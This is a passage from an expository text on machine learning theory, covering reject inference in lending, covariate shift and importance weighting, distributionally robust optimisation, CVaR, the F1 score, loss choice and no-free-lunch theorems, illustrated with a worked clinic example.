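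Better evaluation helped more than better training. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from accepted applicants alone, the typical error was 0.123. They reduced it to 0.011 by repeatedly drawing outcomes for the rejected applicants, using an existing model's scores as probabilities, and averaging the results. For loans averaging $375, they estimated that better training added about $3 of profit per loan and better evaluation about $29. These sums depend on assumed interest and recovery rates, but the difference is large.

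Guessed outcomes can be wrong, so another approach is to work with the range of possible outcomes. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assumes that the odds of an outcome differ by at most a factor Γ between observed and hidden cases with the same input. If half of the accepted applicants with a certain record default and Γ = 2, then between one third and two thirds of the rejected applicants with that record would default. Valdrighi and colleagues use such ranges in training by minimising a loss that assumes roughly the worst outcome in the range for every rejected applicant. They prove that each retrained rule stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would give, and this limit grows with the width of the ranges and the share of rejected applicants. Checking whether Γ is large enough would require the hidden outcomes.

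Uncovering a few hidden outcomes can help if the learner chooses them well. In Mansouri's experiments with loans whose outcomes were known but masked, revealing the most informative 16% of hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses. Revealing a random 16% removed 16%. A hospital could uncover missing outcomes by requesting records from other hospitals, but a lender usually can't, because a loan it never made has no outcome.

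The lender can instead observe the missing outcomes by accepting some applicants at random, as *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) recommends. This is the most reliable fix, but the lender has to make some loans it expects to lose money on. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a cheaper method, which uses the outcomes of applicants whom one loan officer accepted but another might have rejected. This works only if applicants are assigned to officers in a way that is unrelated to risks missing from the records, and it can't help with applicants whom every officer would reject.

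### Examples from a different distribution

Suppose a neighbouring hospital takes over most of the patients who test positive, so the share of the clinic's patients with a positive test falls from 20% to 5%. Patients who test positive still have a 40% chance of being ill, and those who test negative still have a 5% chance. This is **covariate shift**, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same.

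The learner can correct for covariate shift by weighting the old examples:

R_new(h) = E_old[w(x) · l(y, h(x))], where w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

This is **importance weighting**, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to work by Shimodaira in 2000. The weight is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for the clinic's positives and 0.95/0.80 = 1.19 for its negatives. The new weights raise the expected loss of treating everybody from 0.88 to 0.93 and lower that of treating nobody from 1.20 to 0.68, so a clinic limited to these two constant rules should now treat nobody.

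A clinic that can choose among all four rules should keep treating only the positives. Covariate shift never changes the Bayes-optimal rule, because the best action for each input depends only on the outcomes for that input. Weighting matters when H is too small to contain this rule, because the learner then has to decide which inputs to accept errors on.

Large weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 old patients tested positive, but 60% of new ones will. Each positive record then has a weight of 30, and those 20 records carry 60% of the total weight. Shimodaira also suggested raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weight of 30 falls to about 5.5. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that smaller powers reduce the variance but correct less of the shift, and that the best power depends on unknowns such as how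 severe the shift is and how noisy the outcomes are.

The guarantees for importance weighting are also limited, because they require the average squared weight to be finite, which is often false in practice, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017). *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes that the weights are bounded or known exactly. No weighting of the old examples can represent new inputs that never occurred among them, such as applicants whom a lender always rejected.

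Covariate shift also fails to describe many changes. Suppose the share of patients who are ill falls from 12% to 1%, while the test stays equally accurate for ill and healthy people. A positive result then means a 4.7% chance of illness, not 40%. This is below the clinic's 9% treatment threshold, so it should treat nobody. Importance weighting would not correct for this change, because it assumes that the 40% still holds.

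A learner that does not know how the distribution will change can prepare for a whole set Q of possible distributions:

choose h in H to minimise the largest value of E_q[l(y, h(x))] over all q in Q

This is **distributionally robust optimisation**, which is related to Wald's minimax criterion. If Q contains every mix of positive and negative patients, the worst-case loss is 0.95 for treating everybody and 4 for treating nobody, so a clinic limited to constant rules would treat everybody. This protects it against the worst case, but if only 5% of its patients then test positive, its loss is 0.93, compared with 0.68 if it had treated nobody.

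Measured gains from this kind of training are modest. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on three tabular datasets, both within each dataset and across datasets. The robust method in the table concentrates on the hardest training examples.

| Method | Mean accuracy, same dataset | Worst accuracy, same dataset | Mean accuracy, other dataset | Worst accuracy, other dataset |
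|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 77.9% | 63.7% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| Robust training (CVaR-DRO) | 76.1% | **66.4%** | 73.6% | 60.9% |
| XGBoost, an ordinary tree-based method | **79.1%** | 66.1% | **78.2%** | **64.3%** |

Robust training improved the worst accuracy within a dataset, but on a different dataset it did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. A shift to another dataset may lie outside the set of distributions that the method prepares for. XGBoost, which has no special protection against shifts, was almost as good as robust training in the worst case and better everywhere else. This fits an earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which concluded that better ordinary accuracy is likely to bring better accuracy after a shift.

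The distribution also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports an experiment with language models of 411 million weights, each trained on text from a single year. Their excess loss over a model trained on the test year grew with the number of years between training and test, and grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text. *Drift Happens* (2026) finds a similar decline in performance for several kinds of neural network, and reports that the features most useful during the training period lose their value first. Testing on random held-out examples from the training period would not reveal this decline. Testing on the most recent examples better matches the conditions in which people will use the rule.

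### When the average hides the worst cases

Suppose one rule has a loss of 1 in every case, and another has a loss of 100 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected loss of 1, so the framework treats them as equally good, even though an insurer with limited reserves would prefer the first.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, tells the two rules apart. For the worst 5%, it is 1 for the first rule and 20 for the second, since the cases with a loss of 100 make up a fifth of that 5%. If L is the loss and 1 − α is the chosen share, then

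CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

At the minimum, η is the loss at which the worst cases begin.

This criterion can reverse the clinic's choice. Among 1,000 patients, the worst 5% are 50 people. If the clinic treats positives only, these are the 40 missed patients and ten of those treated needlessly, so CVaR is (40 × 10 + 10 × 1)/50 = 8.2. If it treats everybody, CVaR is 1. But when CVaR is calculated over the worst 60% of patients, treating positives only is better again, with 0.87 against 1. The clinic therefore has to choose α as well as the losses, and its choice of α can change which rule is better.

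The framework's methods still work for CVaR. For a fixed η, the expression in braces is an ordinary average over examples, so a learner can minimise it over h and η together. However, CVaR needs more data, because in a sample of 1,000 only the worst 50 examples provide direct information about the size of the worst 5% of losses.

Hidden outcomes make the problem worse. In an example from Mansouri, a lender knows the outcomes of 25% of all cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One rule always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1. Under 0-1 loss, if all the hidden outcomes are 0, the CVaR for the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the first rule and 1 for the second. If they are all 1, the figures are reversed. The lender's records are the same either way, so the lender could not tell which rule is better, even with unlimited data of this kind.

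### A score that is not an average

The **F1 score** is a common measure for classifiers that look for rare cases. It uses the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score cannot be written as the average of a loss on single examples. If it could, a true positive would have to contribute 1, because a sample of one true positive has an F1 of 1, and a false positive would have to contribute 0, because a sample of one false positive has an F1 of 0. A sample with one of each would then average 1/2, but its F1 is 2/3.

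The Bayes-optimal argument fails for F1 because the best action for one patient depends on how the rule does on the others. The best rule in a large population still uses a threshold on p, the probability that a case is positive. The denominator of F1 equals the number of cases the rule labels positive plus the number that really are positive. Labeling one more case positive therefore raises the denominator by 1 and the numerator by 2p on average, which raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the best achievable F1.

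For the clinic, "treat positives only" has 80 true positives, 120 false positives and 40 false negatives, so its F1 is 160/320 = 0.5. The threshold is 0.25, which lies between the 40% chance of illness for positives and the 5% for negatives, so this rule is the best of the four. A learner with good probability forecasts can find the threshold after training by trying several values on held-out examples. But the threshold depends on the whole population. If the disease became rarer, the clinic would have to set it again, even though missing a sick patient would be just as harmful as before.

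### The loss has to come from somewhere

The framework does not determine the loss function. At the clinic, no number of records could show how much worse it is to miss an ill patient than to treat a healthy one. With a predictor that works for many loss functions, the choice can be postponed, but someone still has to make it before acting on a prediction.

Vapnik, in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, put this choice first among the questions that learning theory still had to answer. The answer given there for pattern recognition replaces the usual sum of squared errors by a sum over pairs of examples:

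Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) v(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here f(x) estimates the probability that y = 1, and v(xᵢ, xⱼ) is large when many training inputs lie near both xᵢ and xⱼ. If the errors for two neighbouring patients are both 0.5 and every v is 1, the sum is 1. If the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 0. The total squared loss is 0.5 in both cases. The new criterion therefore penalises errors that have the same sign throughout a region more than errors that cancel out.

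Vapnik combined this criterion with extra constraints on f and compared the result with a support vector machine on four datasets. The error rate fell on all of them, for example from 25.9% to 22.7% in predicting diabetes. The comparison changes the loss and the constraints together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The goal is still to minimise the probability of misclassification, so Vapnik offers a new surrogate for 0-1 loss and leaves open whether 0-1 loss is the right target.

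### No learning without a hypothesis space

The choice of H raises a similar difficulty. David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what became known as a **no-free-lunch theorem**. In the simplest case, where outcomes are yes-or-no and there is no noise, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training sample if we average over all possible target functions with equal weight.

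Suppose three yes-or-no tests give eight possible inputs, and the learner has seen the outcomes for six of them. Four target functions fit these six outcomes, one for each way to fill in the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for the two unseen inputs, it makes no errors under one function, one error under two of them, and two errors under the last, so it is wrong half the time on average across the four. This is true of ERM, and also of a learner that picks the rule with the most training errors.

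Some people conclude from the theorem that learning theory cannot justify any method, because if every algorithm does equally well on average, there seems to be no reason to prefer ERM to its opposite. One reply is that the theorem gives equal weight to all target functions, most of which have no pattern. But anyone who gives this reply must then justify expecting patterns, and expecting a particular kind of pattern.

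Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald give a better reply in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), where they argue that the sceptical conclusion assumes a learning algorithm makes predictions from data alone. Such an algorithm would need a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and the theorem shows that no such preference is best for all targets. But ERM takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis space H, which they call a model. Its guarantee is relative to that model. If uniform convergence holds for H, then with enough examples ERM comes close to the best rule in H, whatever the distribution, while the contrary learner has no such guarantee.

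This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. When there are many inputs and the target is a random table of outcomes, every rule in a small H is wrong about half the time. ERM's guarantee still holds, but the rule it returns is also wrong about half the time. When H contains a good rule, ERM returns one nearly as good, while the contrary learner may return the worst rule in H.

The reply justifies the method but not any particular choice of H. If a clinic leaves the informative test out of its hypothesis space, it will get a poor rule even though the guarantee still holds. Letting H contain every possible rule would not help, as the example of the clinic with ten tests showed. The doctors have to use what they know about the disease to decide which rules are worth considering. If they are wrong, more examples can show that even the best rule in H is poor, but not which rule to add.
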